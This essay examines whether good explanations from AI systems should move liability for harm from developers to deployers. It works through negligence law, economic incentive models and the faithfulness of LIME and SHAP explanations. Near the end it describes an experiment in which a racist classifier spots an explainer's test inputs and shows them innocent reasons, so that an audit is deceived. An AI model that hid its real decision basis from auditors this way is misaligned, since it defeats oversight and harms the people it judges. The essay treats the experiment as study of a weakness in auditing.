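# Using explanation quality to allocate liability between AI model developers and deployers

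## The proposal, and who answers for harm from AI today

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system contributes to an injury, at least two kinds of organisation may be held responsible. The developer builds a model or system and supplies it to others. The deployer uses the system in its own work, as a hospital, bank or employer does. Courts and legislatures are still working out how to divide the loss between them. One proposal would shift some responsibility from the developer to the deployer if the developer gives the deployer a good explanation of why the system produced its output.

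Suppose a hospital buys a diagnostic system from a vendor, which built it on another company's model. Both the vendor and the model company count as developers here. A woman arrives with pneumonia and a history of asthma. The system gives her a low risk-of-death score and suggests sending her home. The screen lists the factors behind the score and shows that her asthma lowered it. The doctor accepts the suggestion, the patient gets much worse at home, and her losses come to $100,000. When she sues, the vendor replies that the mistake was visible on the screen, because the doctor saw the reasons and any doctor knows that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

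The mistake comes from a real model. *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (Selbst, 2020) recounts how the computer scientist Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a system trained on hospital records had learned to treat asthma as a sign of lower risk. Asthma patients in the data did die less often, probably because they notice breathing trouble early and get emergency treatment once they reach a hospital.

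The vendor's reply could be an accusation against the doctor or a claim about the vendor's own liability. In the first reading, the blame form of the proposal, the explanation is evidence about the deployer's care. A doctor who ignored a readable warning was more careless than one who had no warning, so the hospital should pay more. In the second, the protection form, a statute or contract says that a developer who supplies explanations of a stated quality owes less, or owes nothing. Lawyers call such a rule a safe harbour. A court applying it looks at what the vendor supplied and may never consider what the doctor did.

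The difference matters most when nobody at the hospital was careless. If the screen in the example were accurate and complete, but no doctor could have spotted the mistake, the hospital would owe nothing extra under the blame form and the vendor's liability would not change. Under the protection form, the vendor would not be liable and the doctor would not have been negligent, so the patient would bear the $100,000 loss, which makes this form much more dangerous for patients.

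### Who pays for a 100,000-dollar loss

Most claims against a doctor or a hospital are for negligence, which the legal publication Lawfare summarizes as undue carelessness. To recover her 100,000 dollars, the patient must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to meet it and so caused her injury. She can bring the same kind of claim against a developer for careless design or testing. But Selbst stresses that people are not liable under any theory of negligence for harm they could not have prevented by taking more care.

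Under strict product liability, the vendor would owe the 100,000 dollars because its product was defective and the defect hurt the patient, however careful the vendor had been. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) point out in *Accountability of AI Under the Law* that a defendant's explanation of its own conduct therefore has no bearing on whether it must pay. But Selbst notes that in US law the rule applies in full to manufacturing defects, such as a soda bottle that explodes, while courts judge designs and warnings by something closer to a weighing of costs and benefits. A bad rule about asthma is the same in every copy of the software, which makes it look like a design defect, so the reasonableness of the vendor's choices matters again.

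Relative fault divides the loss by each party's share of the blame. If the loss is 100,000 dollars and a jury puts 60 per cent of the blame on the hospital, 30 per cent on the vendor and 10 per cent on the model company, they owe 60,000, 30,000 and 10,000 dollars. The blame form affects what each party owes because the percentages must add up to 100, so any point added to the hospital's share reduces another party's.

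Joint and several liability lets the patient collect the whole $100,000 from any one of the three defendants. She might choose the vendor because it has the money. Without this rule, each defendant owes only its own share, and if the hospital is insolvent, she loses its $60,000 share.

Recourse is the vendor's right to then recover money from the others. After paying 100,000 dollars, the vendor can try to recover 60,000 from the hospital and 10,000 from the model company. If the hospital cannot pay, the vendor, not the patient, bears the shortfall.

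An indemnity is a promise in a contract to cover someone else's losses from specified claims. If the hospital promised to cover whatever the vendor had to pay over clinical use of the system, the hospital would also pay the vendor's 30,000 dollars, bringing its total to 90,000 dollars. The patient could still bring her claim against the vendor because she did not agree to that contract.

That last device, the contract, can undo the others, because a clause in the purchase agreement may already have decided who bears the cost, whatever percentages of fault a jury finds. Pasquale (2019), in *Data informed duties in AI development*, expected corporate lawyers to try to deflect AI liability through contracts. The law review article *Humans Outside the Loop* adds that contractual limits on liability distance the makers of AI products from the harm those products cause and make injured people less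 likely to recover damages. It proposes moving liability the other way, from the humans "in the loop" to those outside it.

Liability determines who pays for harm. Responsibility for safety, which means testing, monitoring, correcting or withdrawing the system, can fall on a different party. Even if the hospital paid all the damages, the asthma rule would still be running in every other hospital that bought the system. The doctor can overrule one score but cannot retrain the model.

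Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, explain why the split arises. Developers know their models' limits and failure modes but not how customers will use the models. The firms that use them know their own use best but may never hear of the failure modes. Reed and colleagues are writing about regulation, not damages, and would keep the regulated firm primarily responsible while matching everyone's duties to their knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. On that approach, a good explanation might justify shifting liability for damages from the vendor to the hospital, but it could hardly justify shifting the duty to repair the model, because the hospital cannot repair it. The two are connected, though, because a developer that never pays damages has less reason to look for the next bad rule.

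### Explanation and documentation

An explanation here is an account of why a system gave a particular output. Doshi-Velez and colleagues distinguish it from a description of how the system makes decisions in general. General information about a system, such as its intended use, tests and known limits, is documentation. Lawmakers ask for both, often under the same names. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) discusses both US credit law, which requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing an applicant, and Federal Reserve guidance, which asks banks to record the design choices, data sources and assumptions behind their models.

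In the hospital, the list of factors beside the score is an explanation. A manual that gives the system's error rate and warns that the vendor never tested it on people with chronic lung disease is documentation. The manual helps the hospital decide whether to buy the system and which patients to use it on. But an error rate is little help in judging whether a particular patient's score is right, and Doshi-Velez and colleagues hold that statistics on overall performance cannot be used to assign blame for a single decision.

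Still, documentation alone can make a deployer look careless. If the manual had included an instruction not to use the system on asthma patients, the hospital would plainly be at fault even with no explanation on the screen. So a law that shifts liability to the deployer because the developer supplied a thorough manual may reach much the same result as the proposal, but it rests on a different argument and requires different evidence.

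### Where the idea comes from

Doshi-Velez and colleagues, a group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, saw explanation as one way to assign blame and compensate people for wrong decisions. They said a useful explanation lets an observer work out how much a given input influenced the output. They recommended holding AI systems to roughly the standard of explanation that the law sets for humans, partly so that people who are legally accountable could not avoid responsibility by blaming the AI system. They also noted that a doctor can usually reconstruct her reasons months later, but nobody can reconstruct an AI system's decision if its inputs were not stored, so someone has to design the system for explanation in advance.

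A court can use an explanation of that kind after the harm, but the blame form works only if the explanation reaches the deployer beforehand. An account reconstructed for trial may show exactly what went wrong with the score, but it can't show that the doctor ignored an explanation when using the score.

Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, started from the opposite case, a system that nobody can explain. Legal tests of intent and causation depend on what a person meant, knew or could have foreseen. With an opaque system there may be little evidence of any of these, even about the people who built it. Bathaee proposes a sliding scale based on how transparent the system is and how closely a human supervises it. The ordinary tests work for a transparent, supervised system, because the person relying on it can foresee what it will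 do. If the system is opaque but supervised, liability depends on whether it was reasonable to rely on it, and blind reliance may itself be evidence of recklessness. If it is opaque and unsupervised, its "creator or user" bears the risk. Bathaee thus ties liability to transparency but leaves a large gap by saying little about how the developer and the deployer should share it.

Selbst comes closest to the blame form. Many AI tools look for patterns that people cannot see, so a doctor often has no principled way to tell an error from an insight. If the decision to use the tool was reasonable, missing an undetectable error cannot be negligent, and the patient goes uncompensated. A readable model changes this for some errors. Selbst argues that in the asthma case, the doctor would know enough that failing to overrule the system could count as malpractice. But if the model had linked pneumonia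 to skin cancer, the doctor would see the link just as clearly and have no idea whether to believe it. Explanation exposes the errors that contradict what experts already know, and nobody can say beforehand how many of a system's errors will be of this kind.

Selbst wants explanation so that injured people have someone to recover damages from, and objects to a rule that lets professionals shed their duties by "buying a fancier computer". Relieving developers of liability is not one of Selbst's aims, so the argument supports only the half of the proposal that makes deployers owe more. The other half needs either a relative-fault rule, under which a larger share for the deployer leaves a smaller one for the developer, or a separate reason to reduce the developer's liability.

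Explanation also matters when a hospital chooses which system to buy. Under negligence rules like those of Germany and the United States, a doctor may generally follow a model that has proved better than human judgment unless the reasons against its advice would be obvious to a competent professional. A hospital choosing between an explainable model and an equally accurate opaque one has good reason to buy the explainable one. If the explainable model is less accurate, the hospital has to weigh the mistakes that explanations would help its doctors catch against the extra mistakes the model would make. This complicates the vendor's case a little, because a hospital that bought an opaque system to avoid blame for ignoring a system's explanations might be blamed for the purchase.

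### What has to be true of the explanation

Negligence doesn't cover harm that more care would not have prevented, so an explanation can add to the deployer's blame only if it gave the deployer a real chance to prevent the harm. Three conditions must be met for the deployer to have had that chance.

The explanation has to be faithful, meaning that it identifies what actually produced the output. Doshi-Velez and colleagues give a testable version of this requirement. Given a patient's data *x*, the system makes a prediction *ŷ*, and the explanation is a simpler rule that makes its own prediction *ỹ* from the same data. The explanation is locally faithful if *ỹ* matches *ŷ* for this patient and still matches when *x* changes slightly. If the explanation lists asthma as having lowered the risk score, then deleting asthma from the record and running the system again should raise the score. If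 the score doesn't change, the explanation was false, and the doctor can hardly be at fault for failing to learn from it. Unfaithful explanations are a greater concern with language models, which can write out a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning before the answer. Reed and colleagues warn that such an account has no necessary connection with the truth. How often explanations pass tests of this kind is an empirical question.

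The deployer also has to be able to use the explanation in time to catch the error. Selbst observes that a wrong diagnosis is often revealed by the harm it causes, which is too late. An explanation is also little help if it lists forty factors and the doctor has ten seconds to read them, or if only a statistician could interpret it.

Finally, the deployer needs the power to act on what it has learned. Mansi, Karusala and Riedl (2025), in *Legally-Informed Explainable AI*, argue that explanations should help people take practical steps and contest a system's output. They note that people who work with AI decision tools often lose agency while remaining liable. The doctor might understand that the asthma line is wrong but have no bed to offer, or work under a policy that punishes departures from the score. In the second case, the hospital may deserve blame for the policy, but the doctor has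 a good defense.

A safe harbour needs these conditions at least as much, because without them it would release the vendor from liability even when nobody could have caught the error.

The condition about power faces a well-known objection. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when a complex automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over it. Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" because the operator takes the blame and so protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver.

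Her cases show that giving people information can do little to help them. During the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank. The operators inferred it from another tank, which misled them because it stayed full, and newspapers blamed human error for the accident. In 2009, the pilots of Air France Flight 447 let the plane stall after ice blocked its airspeed sensors. The plane's angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning resumed. All 228 people on board died, and American headlines focused on the pilots.

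The pattern has exceptions. When a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the technicians had no way of knowing, and the manufacturer got the blame. Elish thinks this was partly because months of inquiry came before the publicity. Her subject is public perception of blame, not legal liability. But jurors who set percentages of fault have such perceptions too, and a screen full of reasons makes a doctor look well informed whether or not she was. This is a serious problem for the blame form, because an explanation that fails all three conditions could still persuade a jury.

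Four questions help to test any rule that ties liability to what a deployer knew: what is the deployer told, what responsibility moves as a result, who judges whether the information was good enough, and what responsibility stays with the developer? In the hospital, the doctor gets a list of factors, and responsibility for some part of the 100,000 dollars might move as a result. A jury could judge the list's quality after the injury, a regulator could do so before the sale, or the two companies could do so themselves when they sign the contract. A vendor would have reason to prefer the last option. The vendor and the model company still have to find and remove the asthma rule, whoever pays.

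## A doctor with an opaque system and a doctor with an explainable one

A rule about who pays for an injury also affects what people do before anyone is injured. If the hospital will owe more because its screen listed asthma among the factors, its doctors have a reason to read the screen. *Explainability matters* (Wei, Verona and colleagues, 2025) models the doctor's incentives with a small mathematical model. It compares two imaginary systems, an "Oracle" that gives a diagnosis without reasons and an "AI Colleague" that justifies its diagnosis as precisely as a doctor would.

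Wei and colleagues worry about defensive medicine, which is care that a doctor chooses in order to avoid lawsuits, such as a needless test. They fear that doctors will agree with opaque systems for the same reason.

### Agreeing with the opaque system

Let *L* be the full liability for one harmful error and *p* the system's accuracy, the probability that it is right about a given patient. The doctor can agree with the system or overrule it, and she owes nothing if she agrees when it is right or overrules it when it is wrong. If she overrules it when it is right, she bears the whole loss, so her payoff is −*L*. If she agrees when it is wrong, she may share the liability with the developer, so her payoff is *X*, a negative number between −*L* (she pays everything) and 0 (the developer pays everything).

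Wei and colleagues give two reasons why agreeing with the machine should cost a doctor less than *L*. She can offer the agreement as evidence that she wasn't careless, and she can claim that a defective product misled her.

On average, agreeing is worth (1 − *p*)*X* to her and overruling is worth −*pL*. She is indifferent when the two are equal:

(1 − *p*)*X* = −*pL*, which gives *p* = *X* / (*X* − *L*)

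At any higher accuracy, agreeing is safer for her. Suppose a court would put 40 per cent of the loss on the doctor, so that *X* = −0.4*L*. The threshold would be 0.4/1.4, or about 29 per cent, and a doctor who thought only of lawsuits would agree with a system that was wrong seven times out of ten. Wei and colleagues concede that a system with accuracy below 50 per cent is unlikely to be certified. But the reasoning applies more strongly to certified systems, because the more accurate the system, the safer it is for the doctor to agree without thinking.

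If the system's accuracy is 0.7, agreeing with it costs the doctor an average of 0.3 × 0.4*L*, or 0.12*L*. If the developer pays the rest of each loss, it pays an average of 0.18*L*. Overruling the system every time would cost the doctor an average of 0.7*L*.

The developer's 0.18*L* may be too high in practice, because the patient has to prove that the product was defective. Wei and colleagues cite a 2018 study that found only 547 product liability cases in 25 EU countries between 2000 and 2016. They expect patients to sue the doctor or the hospital when the developer is harder to sue.

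### Checking the explainable system

With the AI Colleague, the doctor no longer shares liability. She pays *L* whenever she follows a wrong output or overrules a right one, because she should have been able to tell from the explanation whether the output was right. She can now either agree every time, which costs (1 − *p*)*L*, or assess each output herself.

The cost of assessing depends on how good she is at it. Wei and colleagues describe her ability with two probabilities:

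- *d* = *kpE* is the chance that she spots an error when the system has made one.
- *w* = (1 − *k*)(1 − *pE*) is the chance that she rejects an output that was right.

Here *k* is her diligence as a fraction of a perfectly diligent doctor's, and *E* is the quality of the explanation, which can be anything above 0 up to a perfect 1. Her expected cost from assessing is

(1 − *d*)(1 − *p*)*L* + *wpL*

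The first term covers the errors she misses and the second covers the correct outputs she overrules. Setting this equal to (1 − *p*)*L* and cancelling leaves the errors she catches on one side and the correct answers she spoils on the other:

*kpE*(1 − *p*) = (1 − *k*)(1 − *pE*)*p*

Dividing by *p* and solving for *k* gives the diligence at which checking breaks even:

*k* = (1 − *pE*) / ((1 − *p*)*E* + 1 − *pE*)

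With a perfect explanation, the threshold is 0.5 whatever the system's accuracy. As the explanation gets worse, the threshold rises towards 1, so only a near-perfect doctor gains by checking.

With a perfect explanation, a doctor with diligence *k* = 0.6 and the same accuracy of 0.7 catches 42 per cent of the system's errors and wrongly rejects 12 per cent of its correct outputs. With *E* = 0.5, she catches 21 per cent and wrongly rejects 26 per cent.

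| System | What the doctor does | Doctor pays | Developer pays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque | Agrees every time | 0.12*L* | 0.18*L* | 0.30*L* |
| Perfect explanation (*E* = 1) | Agrees every time | 0.30*L* | 0 | 0.30*L* |
| Perfect explanation (*E* = 1) | Checks | 0.258*L* | 0 | 0.258*L* |
| Mediocre explanation (*E* = 0.5) | Agrees every time | 0.30*L* | 0 | 0.30*L* |
| Mediocre explanation (*E* = 0.5) | Checks | 0.419*L* | 0 | 0.419*L* |

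If *L* is $100,000, a perfect explanation reduces the average loss per patient from $30,000 to $25,800. Patients are better off, but the doctor's cost more than doubles, from $12,000 to $25,800. The developer saves $18,000, of which $4,200 comes from better decisions and $13,800 from shifting liability to the doctor.

The mediocre explanation is worse for everyone except the developer. A doctor who checks will do more harm than one who defers, because she overrules too many correct outputs. If she realises this and goes back to accepting every output, patients fare the same as they did with the opaque system, but she pays for all of the errors instead of 40 per cent. At her level of diligence, explanation quality, *E*, has to reach about 0.87 before checking is worthwhile. Wei and colleagues offer no way to measure *E*, so neither she nor a court could tell whether a product met that threshold.

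Judging by the numbers, a hospital worried about liability would buy the opaque system. It would prefer the explainable one, even with perfect explanations, only if courts were going to put at least 86 per cent of the shared loss on its side anyway. Wei and colleagues want regulators to consider explainability when they certify diagnostic systems. That would help, because hospitals could not then buy the most opaque ones.

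### What the formulas take for granted

The formula *d* = *kpE* is not based on an experiment. It implies that a doctor gets better at spotting errors as the system becomes more accurate. Wei and colleagues think it reasonable that a more accurate system with a clearer explanation would help her find mistakes, but it is at least as plausible that greater accuracy would make her worse at finding them. The few mistakes of a very accurate system may be subtle, and a doctor who hardly ever sees a mistake may stop looking. Wei and colleagues cite radiology research that found doctors judge most independently when the AI reads the image after they do, and are less likely to disagree with it when it reads first.

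The formula also leaves out the doctor's own medical knowledge. In the formula, she catches almost no errors when *E* is close to zero, but a doctor who has examined the patient can sometimes tell without an explanation that a diagnosis is absurd.

A more serious problem is that the model holds even a perfect doctor liable. With *k* = 1 and *E* = 1, she never rejects a correct output but catches only 70 per cent of the errors. The model assigns her 0.09*L* for the rest, which by its own terms no doctor could have caught. Negligence law would not make her pay for those errors, and the text of *Explainability matters* is roughly consistent with that, since it sets the standard of care by what another colleague could have noticed. For the doctor with diligence 0.6, this means that 0.09*L* of her 0.258*L* is not due to carelessness. At most 0.168*L* is her fault, and less if the law requires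 her to be reasonable rather than perfect. If the developer's liability really is zero, the patient bears the other 0.09*L*.

A higher *E* always helps in these formulas because it raises *d* and lowers *w*. A false but convincing explanation could make a wrong diagnosis look right or a right one look wrong, which would lower *d* and raise *w*. Wei and colleagues handle this with an exception outside the formulas: they would return some or all of the liability to the developer if the explanation does not match how the system reached its conclusion and a diligent doctor could not have noticed the mismatch.

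This exception is sensible and important, but a doctor may find it hard to use. After an injury, she would have to show that the reasons on the screen were not the real ones, which would probably require access to the developer's model. *A risk-based approach to assessing liability risk for AI-driven harms considering EU liability directive* (2024) agrees that the developer should be responsible for inconsistent explanations, and would hold users responsible for misreading a sound one only under certain conditions. It also concludes, more broadly, that explanations are too unreliable to determine liability at all. That seems too strong if a court can test the particular explanation, but it is a fair objection to any rule that presumes the explanation was good and leaves the doctor to disprove it.

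### Who can avoid the harm most cheaply

The economic case for making the doctor pay rests on the old idea that the loss from an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it at the lowest cost, because that party will then take precautions whenever they cost less than the injury. Without an explanation, the developer is plainly that party for the asthma error, since it can test its model on asthma patients. Once the screen shows that asthma lowered the score, the doctor can prevent this patient's injury by spending a few seconds reading a line.

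This is a good argument for the blame form of the proposal, but it compares the cost of preventing one injury with the cost of preventing all of them. If doctors consult the system 100,000 times a year and take two minutes to check each result, they will spend over 3,300 hours checking and still miss some errors. The developer only has to remove the asthma rule once. The explanation also does not make the doctor the cheapest avoider of an error she has no means of judging, such as Selbst's link between pneumonia and skin cancer.

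*The Foreseeability Paradox* (2026) goes further, using cognitive science and research into how AI models work internally to argue that AI often behaves differently from people in unexpected ways, so the law should not expect people to foresee the harm. Whether anyone can foresee that harm depends largely on the due diligence of the system's creators, who currently have little incentive to do it. The paper would base responsibility on how each party behaved given what it knew about the system's tendencies. A doctor who had actually been told about the asthma rule could still be at fault under that test.

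Wei and colleagues say little about the developer's incentives, but their model implies, worryingly, that a developer with an explainable system may get no liability savings from making it more accurate. Raising accuracy from 0.7 to 0.9 would cut the developer's expected liability from 0.18*L* to 0.06*L* with the opaque system, but would save it nothing with the explainable one, because it already pays nothing. Wei and colleagues accept that, once a product meets the certification standard, explainability matters more to its manufacturer than accuracy does.

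### When the developer can also take care

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models the decisions of both an AI developer and an expert who uses the developer's system, such as a doctor, lawyer or engineer. The developer first decides how much to spend on making the system more reliable, and the expert cannot see this amount. The system then recommends either a safe option or a risky one that may injure a third party. Before choosing between them, the expert can pay to check the recommendation. The check exposes a hallucination, which is a confident and plausible but false output, with some probability less than 1.

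Checks vary with the job. An earlier version of the paper, De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025), gives the examples of a lawyer who finds that a cited case is invented, a doctor who sees that a diagnosis does not fit the symptoms, and an engineer who notices that a bridge is too low for the ships that must pass under it. The paper's model does not include explanations as such, but a good explanation would make the check easier or more likely to succeed.

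If the expert is liable, she pays for any harm her decision causes, so she checks exactly when the benefit to society outweighs the effort. The developer, however, spends nothing on reliability, because it owes no damages and can't charge more for an improvement that buyers can't see. If the developer is liable, it has a reason to invest, but the expert may stop checking because the developer will pay the damages. Her only remaining reasons to check are her reputation and her concern for her clients.

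De Chiara and colleagues conclude that making the expert liable can be better only if it leads her to check. If she wouldn't check anyway, because the system is already reliable or checking is too burdensome, her liability achieves nothing and society loses the developer's investment.

In the example behind one of their graphs, the risky option brings the expert a gain of 4, but 30 per cent of the time it causes harm of 20 to someone else and a reputational loss of 4 to her. A check costs 0.2 and exposes 80 per cent of hallucinations. Reliability is the probability that the system's output rests on sound information; otherwise the output is no better than a coin toss. A liable expert checks favourable recommendations when reliability is between about 0.14 and 0.89, and an expert who isn't liable never checks. If the technology starts at a reliability of 0.5, expert liability produces a total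 net benefit of 1.12, against 0.99 for developer liability. At 0.7, developer liability does better, with 1.78 against 1.74. The two rules produce the same benefit at about 0.65, well below the point at which a liable expert would stop checking, so the developer's investment can be worth more than her checks even where those checks would still be useful.

De Chiara and colleagues infer that the best rule may change as AI improves, with liability moving towards developers. This counts against the view that better AI justifies giving deployers more of the responsibility. The exact point at which the best rule changes means little, because the inputs are invented.

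Better checking can also make the developer less careful. On the same figures, raising reliability by one percentage point saves a liable developer 0.03 in expected damages when nobody checks, but only 0.006 when an expert catches 80 per cent of hallucinations. Some of the resulting cut in spending on reliability is sensible, because the expert would catch many of the same errors anyway. But the developer ignores what extra reliability is worth to the expert, so it may cut too far. An explanation that helped doctors find errors could have this side effect even if the developer remained fully liable.

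The advice reverses if buyers can observe reliability. They will then pay more for a better system, so making the expert liable gives both parties the right incentives. For this, the expert needs trustworthy documentation of how often a system fails before she buys it, but the proposal tends to treat documentation as second best to an explanation of each output. De Chiara and colleagues doubt that buyers have such evidence today, because developers often keep the details of their training data and designs secret. The result also requires the expert to be able to pay damages, and a small clinic might be unable to pay a large award.

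### Releasing the expert who checks

De Chiara and colleagues also consider a conditional rule. The expert is liable for harm if she did not check the recommendation, and the developer is liable if she did. The developer therefore keeps a reason to invest, and the expert has a strong reason to check.

Under this rule, a doctor who checks carefully but misses an error pays nothing, whereas under the AI Colleague model she pays for everything. The rule is closer to how negligence law treats careful people, but it might give developers a motive to make checking difficult, since they are liable only when somebody checks. Buyers who noticed might pay less.

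To apply the rule, a court must be able to verify that the expert checked. If she has little reputation at stake, the court may also have to verify what she found, because she could otherwise discover a hallucination, say nothing and proceed with the risky option at the developer's expense. An expert who cares enough about her reputation will stop on her own, so the court needs to verify only that she checked. Neither fact is easy to establish. A hospital's records might show that the doctor opened the list of factors and kept it on the screen for twelve seconds, but not that she thought about asthma. De Chiara and colleagues acknowledge that courts may not always be able to apply the rule and that the litigation could cost too much.

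Even if courts had all the facts, experts would check too often, because checking would protect them from liability as well as inform them. When the system is so reliable that even this protection doesn't justify a check, the expert is liable by default, so the developer again has no reason to invest. Ordinary developer liability works better in that range.

The two liability rules could also be combined, so that the expert pays for part of the harm and the developer pays for the rest. Each increase in the expert's share improves her decisions but weakens the developer's incentive to invest. Relative fault can therefore balance the two effects, but no split gives both parties the full incentive.

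### Liability that falls with a benchmark score

Gleb Papyshev, Keith Jin Deng Chan and Sara Migliorini propose tying the developer's liability directly to explainability. They set out the idea in a poster, *Optimal AI Liability for Unavoidable Risks*, in Tokyo in April 2025, and presented *Legal Liability for Unavoidable AI Harm Should Depend on Explainability* that July in Chiang Mai, on the International Public Policy Association's panel *AI Governance and Regulation*. They start from harms they regard as inherent in AI, including hallucinations and specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the letter of its goal in a way its designers did not want. Under their rule, the more explainability a developer demonstrates on a benchmark, a standard test for comparing systems, the less liability it faces. Industry would drive the benchmarking standards, and courts would use the results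 to help decide whether a harm was unavoidable or came from a deficient design.

Developers would profit from research they might otherwise neglect, and a court could assess a score more easily than what a doctor noticed in twelve seconds. But this is the protection form of the proposal, with a test score as the condition. A system with an excellent average score can still give a false explanation for one patient. Wei and colleagues' exception would then make the developer pay, while a high score would count in the developer's favour. Letting an industry set the standard that reduces its own liability is also an obvious conflict of interest, unless someone independent of the developers approves the test.

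The word "unavoidable" is also a problem, because it covers the cases in which the protection form leaves the patient with the loss. In De Chiara and colleagues' analysis, when neither the developer nor the expert has to pay for harm to others, the developer invests nothing beyond the baseline and the expert checks only as much as her reputation requires. A benchmark rule would put a developer with a top score in nearly the same position, though the developer would have had to invest in explainability to earn that score.

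## Experiments on whether explanations are true to the model

A benchmark score measures how good a system's explanations are on average. A court dealing with one injured patient has only the list of factors that the hospital's computer stored when the doctor read the model's score for that patient. The list may be evidence about the model if it shows that asthma lowered the score. It may also be evidence about the doctor's care if it shows that she ignored a warning. A false list doesn't prove how the model worked, but it still proves what was on the doctor's screen, which might help her.

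Most such lists are post-hoc explanations. A separate program produces them after the model has given its output, often by varying the inputs and recording how the output changes. For data in tables, such as patient records and loan applications, two popular methods are LIME and Shapley values.

### How the methods assign credit

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It treats the model as a sealed box and imitates it, near one case only, with a formula simple enough to read. For the pneumonia patient it would work like this:

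1. The program makes thousands of altered copies of her record, changing or removing some entries at random in each.
2. It runs every copy through the model and stores the score.
3. It gives more weight to the copies that most resemble her real record. A copy at distance *D* gets the weight exp(−*D*²/*σ*²), where *σ* sets how quickly the weight falls away.
4. It picks a handful of entries and finds the weighted sum of them, *g*, that comes closest to the model's own scores, *f*. In symbols, it minimises the total of weight × (*f* − *g*)² over all the copies.

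The numbers in that sum are the explanation. A negative number beside asthma means that asthma lowered the score.

The method has exposed bad models. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on a classifier that sorted internet discussion posts into Christianity and atheism, and correctly sorted 94 per cent of the posts held back from training. The explanations showed that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. Any reader could see that relying on these words was absurd, just as any doctor could see that the asthma rule was.

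But the formula only approximates the model. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that no simple formula may be faithful to the model if it behaves in a complicated way even on records similar to the patient's. They suggest measuring how well the formula matches the model on the altered copies and showing the user the result. A vendor could easily store that figure with each explanation, and a court would find it useful.

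Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a shared cost among the players. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, set out several ways to apply them to a model. In the easiest one to follow, the program starts from a baseline, which is a comparison record such as a typical patient. It changes the baseline's entries to the real patient's entries one at a time and records how far the output moves at each step. An entry's credit is the average size of its step over every possible order. With *n* entries, the credit for entry *i* is

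Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

where *S* is a set of entries already changed, *v*(*S*) is the output at that point, and the sum covers every set that leaves out *i*. The credits always add up to the gap between the patient's output and the baseline's. SHAP is a popular family of programs for estimating these values.

Suppose a lender's model approves a loan only if the applicant passes both an income check and a credit history check. A particular applicant passes both. Approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0.

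| Order of the changes | Baseline fails both checks | Baseline already passes on income |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then history | Income 0, history 1 | Income 0, history 1 |
| History, then income | Income 1, history 0 | Income 0, history 1 |
| Average credit | Income ½, history ½ | Income 0, history 1 |

The model, the applicant and the decision are the same in both columns, and both answers are correct. Her income and credit history contribute equally to the approval when she is compared with someone who fails both checks, but her credit history accounts for all of it when she is compared with someone whose income was already good enough.

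The same arithmetic could leave asthma out of the explanation on the hospital's screen. If the baseline patient also has asthma, changing that entry does nothing, so asthma gets no credit regardless of the order in which entries are changed. The doctor would get no warning even though the vendor had calculated everything correctly. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which covers explanations of models of physical processes such as heat flow, recommends reporting the baseline with the explanation because changing the baseline changes the question being answered. A stored explanation is therefore incomplete without its baseline.

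Another version of the method replaces the single baseline with averages over the training data, and it can give credit to an input that the model never uses. Sundararajan and Najmi describe a model that squares one number, *y*, and ignores another, *x*. If the only record with a high *y* is also the only one with a high *x*, *x* gets half the credit for that record. They found the same fault in a simple model of diabetes progression. Seven of its ten inputs had no effect on its predictions, but this version still gave them credit. A doctor might overrule a sound score because the explanation named a factor that the model hadn't used.

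### Disguised bias and conflicting explanations

The best-known experiments on these methods are several years old and used models much smaller than today's. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019, final version 2020) set out to build a racist model with innocent explanations. They used records of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida and began with a classifier that labelled people high-risk purely by race. They then exploited a weakness in both methods, which rely on altered copies of records that tend not to look like real people. They trained a second classifier to tell copies from real records, and the combined system used race to decide on real defendants and a made-up feature unrelated to race to decide on copies.

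LIME then ranked the made-up feature first for every defendant in the test set. In one case, the weight on race went from −0.42 to zero and the weight on the made-up feature from zero to 0.42. SHAP was harder to fool. The trick removed race from first place for 84 per cent of defendants with one made-up feature, and for 67 per cent with two. The version built to fool SHAP also gave the racist answer only 91 per cent of the time, because it misclassified some real defendants as copies.

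The system still sorted real defendants by race, so comparing its results for Black and white defendants would have quickly revealed the discrimination that an inspector relying on the explanations would have missed.

Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) later repeated the experiment in *SHLIME* and found combinations of LIME and SHAP that detected the bias substantially better. But *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey of the field, reports a proof that this kind of disguise remains possible even when the model's predictions are public, if the auditor relies on post-hoc explanations and does not inspect the model itself.

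Doing this would be fraud, and most vendors won't do it. But respectable explanation methods often contradict each other, which is a problem even for honest vendors. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work, and 21 of them had often run into disagreements. One had seen a loan refusal where one method indicated that a bankruptcy had contributed to the decision and another indicated that it had counted in the applicant's favour.

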